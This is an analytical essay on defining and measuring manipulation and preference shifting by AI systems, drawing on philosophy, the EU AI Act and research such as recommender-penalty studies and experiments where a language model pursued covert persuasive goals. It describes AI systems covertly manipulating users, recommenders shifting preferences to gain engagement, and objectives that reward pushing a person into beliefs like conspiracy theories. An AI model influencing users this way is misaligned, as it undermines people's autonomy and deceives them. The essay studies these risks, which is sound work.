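### Hidden influence and bypassed reasons

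The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. On their account, intent is necessary but not sufficient, because the influence must also be covert. A push poll can therefore qualify as manipulation, while open counselling doesn't. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly contrasts a chatbot's stated intent, such as to help or inform, with a hidden one, such as to sell more. A boot shop's assistant has a hidden intent if it asks about width in order to clear stock while appearing only to help.

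The philosopher Robert Noggle distinguishes accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Noggle's own is a trickery account, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks should govern them. On this account, a counsellor isn't manipulating a client by pointing out a reason the counsellor thinks is good, but a campaigner is manipulating voters by trying to frighten them with a rumour the campaigner considers trivial.

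Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) warn in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, and give guilt trips as a counterexample. Suppose a mother asks her son, "After everything I've done for you, you can't visit for one weekend?" The son may know what she is doing, feel guilty anyway, and go. Carroll, Chan and colleagues would call influence coercion if the person is aware of it but doesn't agree to it. That label doesn't fit the son's case well, because he could stay home with no penalty beyond his own guilt.

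Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason handles the guilt trip better, but it also has problems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention graphic smoking warnings, which provide no new information yet don't seem clearly manipulative. Perhaps the fear they cause is acceptable because the danger really is serious. If so, we need to know whether an emotion is appropriate, and we can't determine that from the asker's intent or the listener's awareness.

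Experimental evidence suggests that openness reduces influence. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. People's beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards that aim when the interface exposed the chatbot's tactics and incentives. The interface also explained how the tactics worked, so announcing the aim alone might have less effect. Merely labelling a chatbot as an AI might have no effect. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that such labels don't stop people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots and may even deepen their trust.

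### Influence that nobody intended

Suppose a doctor asks a patient who is leaving hospital, "Wouldn't you be happier at home?" The doctor believes this is a neutral way to find out whether the patient would prefer home or a care home. The patient was undecided but, after hearing the question, wants to go home. On both the intent view and Noggle's account, the doctor hasn't manipulated the patient.

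That is a fair judgment of the doctor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner developed their definition of intention for judgments about moral responsibility like this one. But anyone who has to arrange the patient's care needs to know whether the patient's answer reflects a settled preference or the wording of the question, and the doctor's sincerity doesn't help with that. Sincerity may even make the problem worse, because a person who doesn't notice that a question is slanted won't correct for the slant.

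When software chooses a question, there may be no intent behind it. Suppose a travel company's software tries a hundred wordings on real customers and keeps the one that leads to the highest-scoring trips, which turns out to be the question about the sea. The developers have never read that question, and the program that now asks it only displays the same sentence to every customer.

If we guaranteed that the same users would come to prefer the coast anyway, this program would still display the sentence, so by Ward and colleagues' test it doesn't intend to change their preference. They discuss a similar case in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent was trained with a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end, so by the same test it didn't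 intend to collect coins.

Published definitions of manipulation differ on such cases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires that a manipulator *deliberately* circumvent or weaken a person's capacity to reason, which nobody did here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which is closer to what happened to the customers.

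A defender of the intent view can reply that the conversions still explain why the company asks this question, because they made it beat the other wordings. Similarly, flowers have a scent because it attracts insects, although no one planned it. We could therefore replace "Did anyone mean to change people?" with "Would this question have won if its effect on people's preferences hadn't counted?" By this test, the question about the sea won because of its influence, since the harmless question beats it by 5.5 to 5.4 when the developers score the trips by people's earlier preferences.

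This is probably the best version of the view for machines, since it doesn't depend on finding a mind with intentions. But developers can apply it only if they know what people wanted beforehand. Under this version, the question about the sea in the earlier example is also acceptable if the service chose it only because more people answered it, even though the question converts just as many users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe an account by the philosopher Marcia Baron that might cover both cases, in which a manipulator need only have some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company arguably fits that description if it knows its software may select influential questions and never checks.

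### Objective or effect in European law

The European Union's AI Act covers effects as well as intent. Article 5 of the European Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour. Parliament's June 2023 version, which Franklin and colleagues quote, covered techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the final Act kept both alternatives.

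The system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the underlying goal is to preserve people's ability to decide for themselves.

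The word "purposefully" makes the rule depend on intent again. The travel company could argue that it used no purposefully manipulative technique, because nobody chose the question about the sea for its influence. Franklin and colleagues also point out that the rule protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system might therefore change what someone wants now and affect their behaviour only much later, when the harm would be hard to trace back to the system.

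Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) the week Article 5 began to apply, and the final version dates from July 29, 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the draft was meant to make enforcement consistent but was not binding.

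The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the ban on manipulation in force. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and these bans have applied since December 2, 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the new rules if generating such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

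A similar test for manipulation could cover the travel company, since a developer can foresee that selecting questions by the scores that follow will favour influential ones. But the new test applies only to the two kinds of material. The older ban on manipulation requires material distortion and significant harm, even if someone uses an AI system to ask a question purely to change a person's mind.

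## Whether the size of the change draws the line

The European ban on manipulation covers only techniques that *materially* distort people's behaviour. The *size view* uses a threshold like this as its only test. Its defenders grant that almost any question may affect the person who answers it somewhat. They object only if the question changes the person's standard of judgment a lot, or a lot compared with what the asker learns. This test can be applied without working out why a program asked the question.

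In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose such a principle, bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. They combine it with four other principles, including one against making people's factual errors worse, so they don't rely on size alone.

### Measuring a shift

One common measure is the *total variation distance* between people's preferences with and without the action. For each option, we take the gap between the shares of people who prefer it in the two cases, then add up the gaps and halve the total. Without any question, the travel service's users split 50–50 between coast and mountains. After the question about the sea they split 60–40, so the distance is

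½ × (|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5|) = 0.1.

A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. For preferences that come in degrees, an effect size, such as the d of 0.24 for the question-behaviour effect, similarly measures the size of the change.

Both measures describe a population, so they can hide what happened to individuals. A distance of 0.1 could mean that one user in ten switched completely, or that every user became 10 percentage points more likely to pick the coast. If the service tosses a coin to decide whether to mention the sea or the peaks, the distance for all users together is 0, even though one user in ten has changed. Measuring coast-lovers and mountain-lovers separately would reveal the change as a distance of 0.1 in each group.

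The other version of the view divides the shift by the information gained. For more and less persuasive versions of the question about the sea, the figures are:

| Mountain-lovers converted | Distance | Information about earlier preferences | Distance per bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.85 bit | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.61 bit | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.31 bit | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0 bits | Unlimited |

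The ratio is high for the most persuasive questions, as it should be, but it can also be high for trivial ones. A question that converts one user in a thousand and yields 0.001 bit has a ratio of 1, which is worse than the ratio for a question that converts a quarter of all users. The ratio is more useful when the questions being compared yield about the same amount of information.

### Penalising shifts in a recommender system

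*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a developer might apply the size view to a system that picks videos or posts. They propose that, before releasing such a system, developers estimate how it would shift people's preferences, flag suspicious shifts, and train the system to avoid them.

Developers can't observe preferences directly, so the method starts with records of what users saw and what they picked. A neural network is trained to estimate each user's current preferences from this history, so that the estimates predict the user's next choice. This requires the developers to assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new recommender, they have it show items to a simulated user, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add that choice to the history and repeat.

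Carroll, Dragan and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They pick some shifts they consider reasonably safe and measure how far a recommender departs from them. One "safe shift" is no change at all, and another is whatever change would occur if the recommender showed items at random. Let x be the item a user picks, u the user's preferences at that moment, and v the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. If x·u is the item's value to someone with preferences u, then

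D = the sum over all steps of the expected value of (x·u − x·v).

For example, a video that the user now values at 8, but would have valued at 3, adds 5 to D.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users all started near 130 degrees and tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see. They also chose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving them there. A short-sighted recommender maximized engagement at the next step, and a far-sighted one maximized it over the whole interaction. The penalised versions gave equal weight to an item's value under the user's current preferences, initial preferences and preferences after random recommendations. The distances below are differences between the reported scores.

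| Recommender | Engagement | D from initial preferences | D from preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender drove users into one region of the circle and got the most engagement. Judged by users' initial preferences, the items they picked had slightly negative value. The penalty removed most of this shift but also reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30 percent, which the researchers describe as a slight loss.

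The negative figure means that users picked items that would have suited their initial preferences even better than their later ones. Because D can be negative, it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. It measures how much a recommender's apparent success depends on changed preferences, and it ignores any change that doesn't affect the value of what people picked.

The figures in the table rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which no company would have. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the penalised far-sighted system still scored higher than the unpenalised one, but the estimates could greatly overstate the worse system's score. One unpenalised recommender had an estimated combined score of 7.17 on the three kinds of value, but its true score was 3.36. A developer could have relied on the estimates to rank the systems, but not to check a system's score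 against a fixed limit. The researchers also built the simulation so that a far-sighted system would gain by shifting users' preferences, so the results don't show how much real recommenders shift them.

### Large changes that people want

A good piano teacher can turn a child who hates practising into one who loves Bach. This is a much larger change than the question about the sea makes, yet few parents would call it manipulation. In later work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues note that being influenced may be the main reason to use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also criticise evaluating a system by how people's preferences would have developed without it, because this gives up on helping people do better than that.

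Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, so that only influence beyond the tutor's counts. This allows good teaching, but only because somebody has already decided that the tutor's influence is acceptable. A better reply is to treat a large shift as a reason to investigate. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues do this and accept that it will penalise some harmless systems.

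If only large shifts trigger an investigation, it will miss some small ones that matter. For example, a chatbot that converts one voter in 200 from the leading side changes the winner of an election that would otherwise end 50.2 percent to 49.8. The distance is 0.005, a twentieth of the distance produced by the question about the sea.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose the travel service asks about the sea before every booking, and each time converts a fifth of the users who still prefer the mountains. After n questions, the share who prefer the coast is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ.

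| Questions so far | Prefer the coast | Added by the latest question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 10 points |
| 2 | 68% | 8 points |
| 5 | 84% | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 95% | 1.3 points |

A limit of 10 points per question would permit all ten questions. The later ones look milder than the first only because fewer mountain-lovers are left to convert. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves something similar about how far people follow advice: a small influence at each step can add up to a large one over a long relationship.

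The natural repair is to limit the total. Kanwal and Tran write Δ(t) for the distance, at time t, between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline. They require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and the sum of Δ(t) over all times ≤ B.

They describe the first condition as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far people are from the baseline at any moment, not how far they have moved since the previous moment. If δ is 0.1, the travel service may ask about the sea once, but a second question would take its users to 0.18 and exceed the limit. So the formula prevents accumulation better than the description suggests. Under the second condition, a change uses up more of the budget the longer it lasts. A shift of 0.1 that begins at the first of ten bookings and lasts through the rest uses up 1.0, while one that begins at the last uses up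 0.1. That seems right, since the earlier shift affects more trips.

Neither condition helps if ten travel companies each ask the question once. Every company stays within its own limit, but the combined effect on the users is the same as if one company had asked ten times.

A defender of per-question limits might reply that influence fades. If half of the converts went back to preferring the mountains before each new question, the coast share would level off at about 67 percent. If only a tenth went back, it would level off at about 86 percent. People may also learn to resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which, under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting the opinions of users who react to them. Whether small shifts add up to a large one therefore depends on how long they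 last, which can't be measured straight after one question.

### Distant from what?

Measuring a distance also requires a baseline. Suppose 50 percent of users prefer the coast in January, and the weather alone would raise that share to 65 percent by June. In June the service asks users about the sea, and the question persuades a fifth of those who still prefer the mountains, bringing the share to 72 percent. The shift is 0.22 compared with January and 0.07 compared with June without the question, so a limit of 0.1 forbids the question under the first baseline and permits it under the second.

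Using the size of a change to distinguish gathering information from influencing the evaluator requires a baseline. A developer can choose one by convention and apply it consistently, which makes the measurements comparable. But that choice will decide some of the hard cases before anyone measures anything, so the developer needs to justify it separately.

Experiments on people face the same difficulty. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested how far its model Gemini 3 Pro could shift people's views on public policy, investment and nutritional supplements. The researchers randomly assigned 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India to one of three conditions. In the first, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the second, it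 had the covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. In the third, participants read static cards instead of talking to the model.

Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started out neutral or on the side that the model or the cards favoured had a *strengthened* belief if they moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. Those who started on the other side had a *flipped* belief if they crossed the midpoint. By this rule, a move from 49 to 51 is a flip but a move from 10 to 49 is not, so the measure records the direction of a view better than the size of a change.

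| Topic | Outcome | After cards | After model with covert goal | After model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | Strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment | Flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | Strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy | Flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Supplements | Strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Supplements | Flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

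The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. Behaviour changed less than belief did. On investment, 60 to 62 percent of those who had talked to the model staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who had read cards. On policy, 39 to 40 percent of those who had talked to the model signed a petition, compared with 34 percent of those who had read cards. On supplements, neither measure differed clearly between the groups.

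The researchers had picked cards that favoured one option, so the study compares talking to a slanted model with reading slanted cards. The model's full effect was probably larger than the gap between them. The supplement cards, which were made to look like reviews from focus groups, were also unusually persuasive. The odds of a strengthened belief about supplements were only 1.04 times as high after the manipulative model as after the cards. If the supplement cards had worked only as well as the investment cards, the same 59 percent would have given a ratio of about 7. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the cards may explain part of the difference between topics.

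We also shouldn't treat these figures as measuring changed standards. The investment task asked people to maximise profit over five years, so those who moved their money had most likely changed their beliefs about the funds.

### Tactics are a poor substitute for measurement

Counting a model's manipulative tactics does not seem to be a reliable way to estimate the size of a shift, so developers would still need human participants. In the policy experiments, the researchers had a language model check responses for eight such tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of responses when the tested model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal, but the two versions changed people's beliefs about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging a group of people with more.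 These are correlations, so the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link. It scored 13 models for manipulation in 1,000 scenarios and reported a correlation of about −0.89 between manipulation and the user's resistance. But a language model played the user, and the correlation compares averages over many conversations, which hides the differences between individual conversations. The DeepMind experiments are better evidence about people, and they suggest that a developer has to measure the audience to know how much a question changes it.

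### Choosing questions and setting limits

Size is most useful for choosing between questions that give the same information. Suppose the travel service has another wording that changes nobody's preferences but is so confusing that one mountain-lover in five ticks "coast" by mistake. It reveals the same amount about earlier preferences as the question about the sea, 0.61 bit, because the same mix of people gives each answer. The confusing wording is preferable on size, whatever anyone thinks of coast holidays, because its distance is 0 and that of the question about the sea is 0.1. A service that used the score at the time of the trip would choose the question about the sea, which scores 6.4 against 5.4 for the confusing wording.

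Limits on the size of the change help when developers can't say which preferences would be good for people, because they restrict the damage if the developers guess wrong. To check whether it is staying within a limit, the service could question only some users, chosen at random, and compare the trips that the questioned and unquestioned groups pick from a plain list. It would need about 400 users in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 10 percentage points, and about 40,000 for a shift of 1 point. A small company could therefore adopt a strict limit but have too few users to tell reliably whether it had exceeded that limit.

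## What the person would otherwise have wanted

Someone who loved nightclubs at twenty may prefer gardening at fifty without anyone having manipulated them. On the *baseline view*, a system influences a person only if it changes how their standard of judgment would otherwise have developed. Suppose a system asks this person about roses, and they come to prefer gardening. The question was harmless if they would have developed that preference anyway, but it was influence if they would otherwise have kept preferring nightclubs, whatever the asker intended and however slight the change.

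This seems fairer than requiring that people's preferences not change. Developers also don't have to decide which preferences are good for people. They only have to work out which ones people would otherwise have had, and whether they can depends on what "otherwise" means.

### Reward functions that change

Carroll and colleagues formalize the view by modeling a person whose cognitive state θ can change, where each state has its own reward function R_θ. They also assume the system has an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which it does nothing at every step.

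People change even when the system does nothing. Over H steps a person passes through a sequence of states, and the *natural reward evolution* is the probability of each possible sequence under inaction:

P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

A policy π influences the person if it gives these sequences any other probabilities:

P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. This is broader than a control incentive because it includes influence that is a side effect, such as the conversions that result when the travel service mentions the sea only to get more answers.

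The definition covers whole sequences, so it also catches changes that cancel out on average, such as when the service tosses a coin to decide whether to mention the sea or the peaks. It still misses some changes to individuals. Suppose one user in ten would have switched unprompted, and the service prevents those switches but causes an equal number among similar users. The probabilities are then the same as if the service had done nothing, although many users want something different from what they would otherwise have wanted.

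### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Each version of Bob gives each action a reward per step:

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

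Suppose a developer adds up the rewards that Bob gives at each step, whatever his state at that step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the later rewards more than make up for the initial −100.

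Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple problems in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward after the person switches to the second is higher than any policy could achieve without the switch, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it.

The two Bobs could keep answering each other with more extreme figures without end. If natural Bob knew that a single push would lead to years of conspiracy theories, perhaps he should rate the push at −10,000 rather than −100, but the other Bob could then raise his own figures in reply.

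Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. In a second example, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer being left alone. Yet over two steps, influencing the person and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving them alone throughout scores 5 + 5 = 10. The system therefore influences the person against the wishes of both selves, only because the influenced self uses bigger numbers.

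### The reluctant poet

An obvious fix is to judge every step by Bob's initial preferences. Three steps of conspiracy theories then score −300, so the system leaves him alone. But a system might still gain from changing people even if their changed preferences don't count.

Even when an AI assistant's policy is judged by a person's initial preferences, the best policy can be one that changes them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't doing anything about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he will dislike living as a poet. By his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although as a poet he gives each step a reward of −10. The policy scores well because Derek lives the life he initially wanted, and the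 change in his preferences is a side effect that adds nothing to the score.

Judging the outcome by the natural reward evolution doesn't protect Derek either. If the assistant did nothing, he would still want to be a poet, so his preferences in that case would also favor the push. A baseline can serve as a *judge*, supplying the preferences used to score the outcome, or as a *limit*, setting a course of development that the system may not alter. Only a limit rules out influence, but the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues use a baseline as a judge.

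Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column of the table covers the case where Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts with his ambition, and the system can plan at least three steps ahead.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong | Whom it pushes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Making people easier to please pays off | Bob |
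| Final reward | The person at the end, about every step | Earlier objections count for nothing | Both |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, about every step | The system holds people to preferences they might outgrow | Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step under inaction | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them | Derek |
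| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with the natural evolution as a limit | The limit may leave the system little to do | Neither |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Quick forms of influence still pay off | Derek |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | One version's objection can block a policy | Neither |

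The problem with initial reward is clearest if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. The system will then keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it will push him back toward them. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because while he still believes them he will ask for more.

Looking only one step ahead fails for a different reason. Clickbait wins a click at once but makes people distrust the site later, so a short-sighted system uses it while a longer-sighted one may not. Developers can also fail to notice that a system is looking far ahead, for example when a recommender picks only one video at a time. Carroll and colleagues show that such a recommender converges on the best long-term policy if it picks by predicted viewing time for the whole session, its predictions are accurate enough, and its developers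 keep retraining it on the results.

### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD is short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that version θ of the person expects from policy π. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ the person could come to have.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

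This rule permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would later favour whichever career the system had promoted, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore permits the system to push Taylor in either direction, but gives it no basis for choosing between them.

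A person's possible selves usually disagree more than Taylor's do. Natural Bob prefers inaction to any policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory, so only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations too.

What it permits also depends on what else a system could do. Suppose a traveller prefers the mountains. If the travel service asks nothing, it books the coast, which is worth 0 to a mountain-lover and 10 to a coast-lover. If it asks the harmless question, it books the mountains, which are worth 1 to a mountain-lover and 0 to a coast-lover. As long as nothing could turn this traveller into a coast-lover, only the mountain-lover's view counts, so the harmless question is permitted.

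Suppose that the service could also mention the sea, which could make the traveller love the coast. A coast-loving traveller would lose 10 points if the service asked the harmless question and acted on the answer. The rule forbids the service from doing so, even though the traveller will love the coast only if the service mentions the sea. Yet the rule lets the service mention the sea and then book the coast, because the traveller gets the same trip as under inaction, whichever preference they end up with. The rule protects people from outcomes that are worse by any standard they might come to hold, but it doesn't stop the service from changing which standard they hold.

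### Choosing the baseline

How well the definition of influence works depends on the course of events it uses for comparison. In the earlier example, the travellers' preference for the coast would rise from 50 percent in January to 65 percent in June, or to 72 percent if the service mentions the sea. Suppose that earlier summers suggested a rise to only 60 percent, and that a rival service could have asked the same travellers its own question first.

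| Baseline | Share who prefer the coast in June | Change due to mentioning the sea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences frozen in January | 50% | 22 points |
| A forecast from earlier summers | 60% | 12 points |
| The service does nothing | 65% | 7 points |
| A rival mentions the peaks | 52% | 20 points |
| A rival mentions the sea | 72% | None |

The last row is the most worrying. If every company mentions the sea, a traveller who avoids one company will hear the same question from another, so no single company makes a difference to what the traveller is asked.

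Fixing people's preferences as of a given day avoids that problem but counts all later change as influence. This would be a large error even over two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

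If someone departs at random from their usual answer 20 percent of the time, two of their answers will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time. A developer who compared one answer from before an AI system's release with one from after it would see a change in about a third of cases, even if the system had influenced nobody.

A forecast has to separate this noise from real development, and both seem to have been present. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have decided on reflection that the other facts were irrelevant, which a good forecast would include, or they may have got tired, which it would leave out. Everyone in the analysis also answered at least 180 comparisons, so the study can't show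 how they would have changed without the repeated questioning.

Even a "do nothing" baseline, which sounds simpler than a forecast, requires someone to define what doing nothing means for a system built to act. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used for social media, including posts in chronological order, random recommendations, another company's recommender and no platform at all. Their own clickbait example uses ordinary news as the default, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

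What a person would have wanted without intervention is also not always worth protecting. Kanwal and Tran think a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect things like addiction or discrimination. If a smoker would otherwise have kept wanting cigarettes, any question that makes them want to quit influences them in the formal sense. A defender of the baseline view can reply, surely rightly, that influence isn't always wrong, but then something other than the baseline has to separate helpful questions from manipulative ones.

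The example of the child who asks its parents about a career shows that a default can completely decide the verdict. Armstrong and colleagues made "ask the mother" the default, which stipulates that she is right. If she would say "banker" and the father "doctor", walking straight to the money scores 9.9. If the default were to ask the father, the same walk would score −0.1, even though neither parent's opinion would have changed. A default of asking nobody isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever career is worth more.

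### Silence and missing preferences

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, so by their definition doing nothing can never influence anyone. But people react to silence. If an assistant comments on most of Alice's meals and says nothing about tonight's burger, she may reasonably conclude that it has no objection. And if she has relied on the assistant's advice for five years, going quiet now can't turn her back into the person she would have been without it.

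A hiker who has no view about boot width will still have none if nobody asks. Compared with that baseline, every question that gives the hiker a view counts as influence, however carefully the assistant words it. Letting the unasked hiker judge doesn't help, because that hiker considers wide and narrow boots equally good.

A developer could choose a default question and compare all others with it. If 70 of 100 hikers want wide boots after one wording and 50 of 100 after another, using the second wording as the default makes the first look like a push towards wide boots. Using the first as the default makes the second look like a push towards narrow ones. Averaging the two gives 60, but a third wording could change the average. The baseline view fails here because there is no fact about what the hiker would otherwise have wanted.

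### Approval afterwards

If a person's past views provide no standard, perhaps their future views can. *Nudges* steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option. Their defenders say that a good nudge makes people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein (2024) takes people's own judgments as a good though imperfect test of their welfare, but asks whether the judgments from before or after the nudge should count. If a nudge changes someone's preferences, they may like a result they would never have sought.

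Judging afterwards has an obvious appeal. A child who hated practising the piano may be glad at thirty that a teacher persisted. Kanwal and Tran include a test of this sort among their principles. They write D(τ; θ_T) for how dissatisfied a person is with the whole course of events τ, judged by the preferences θ_T they have at the end, and require

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of regret they will tolerate.

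Bob passes this test. After a single conspiracy theory, he gives the system's action a reward of 100, whereas natural Bob would have given inaction a reward of 10. The question about the sea converted the traveller, who also approves of the coast trip. Both people judge by standards that the influence changed. Thorough influence is even more likely to pass the test than clumsy influence, since a half-converted Bob might still complain.

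Requiring approval both before and after would exclude Bob. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 judging nudges by whether people later approve of them, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in 2022 that this test can mislead when the nudge was illegitimate. He suggested the stricter requirement of approval both before and after, which ParetoUD extends to all the selves a person could become.

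| Change | Does the person approve beforehand? | Does the person approve afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No |
| Taylor becomes a cook | Yes | Yes |
| A child comes to love the piano | No | Yes |
| A hiker comes to want wide boots | No view | Yes |

The stricter test rules out the piano lessons as well as the conspiracy theories, and it gives no clear answer about the boots. "Afterwards" is also vague. Bob might leave the conspiracy theorists after ten years and regret the whole thing, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result of their test depends on when it is applied.

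### Agreeing to be changed

The best way to defend the baseline view is to stop predicting what a person would have wanted and consider instead what changes the person would have agreed to. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone wishes they didn't enjoy gossip. People also have preferences about *how* their preferences form. A person may be happy to grow fond of opera by listening to it but object to growing fond of it through subliminal messages.

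Alice's assistant may refuse her a burger because she asked it to beforehand, knowing roughly how she would feel later. Without the assistant, she would probably want the burger at eight in the evening, so her request doesn't describe what she would otherwise have wanted. It is closer to a rule about which of her wishes should take priority. Bob made no such request and would have refused to make one, so the two cases can be told apart by consent in advance but not by approval afterwards.

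If nobody asked for consent, someone defending the influence can appeal to what the person would want after reflection, with full information and no pressure. But nobody can be in that position. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer would have to be omniscient. Franklin and colleagues add that choosing these conditions expresses a preference about preferences. Some people, for example, trust calm reflection, while others feel that their true wishes emerge when they are excited or in love.

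Getting actual consent is also difficult. A shopping assistant can't warn the hiker that its next question might create a preference about width without drawing attention to width. It could ask more generally whether the hiker would like to hear about features they may not have considered. That kind of permission seems good enough for boots, but it is much weaker when a change is so large that the person can't foresee what agreeing to it will be like, which is how Paul describes becoming a parent. As Carroll and colleagues summarize the argument, Paul holds that there is no rational basis for choosing such a change, because the choice replaces the standard by which one would judge it.

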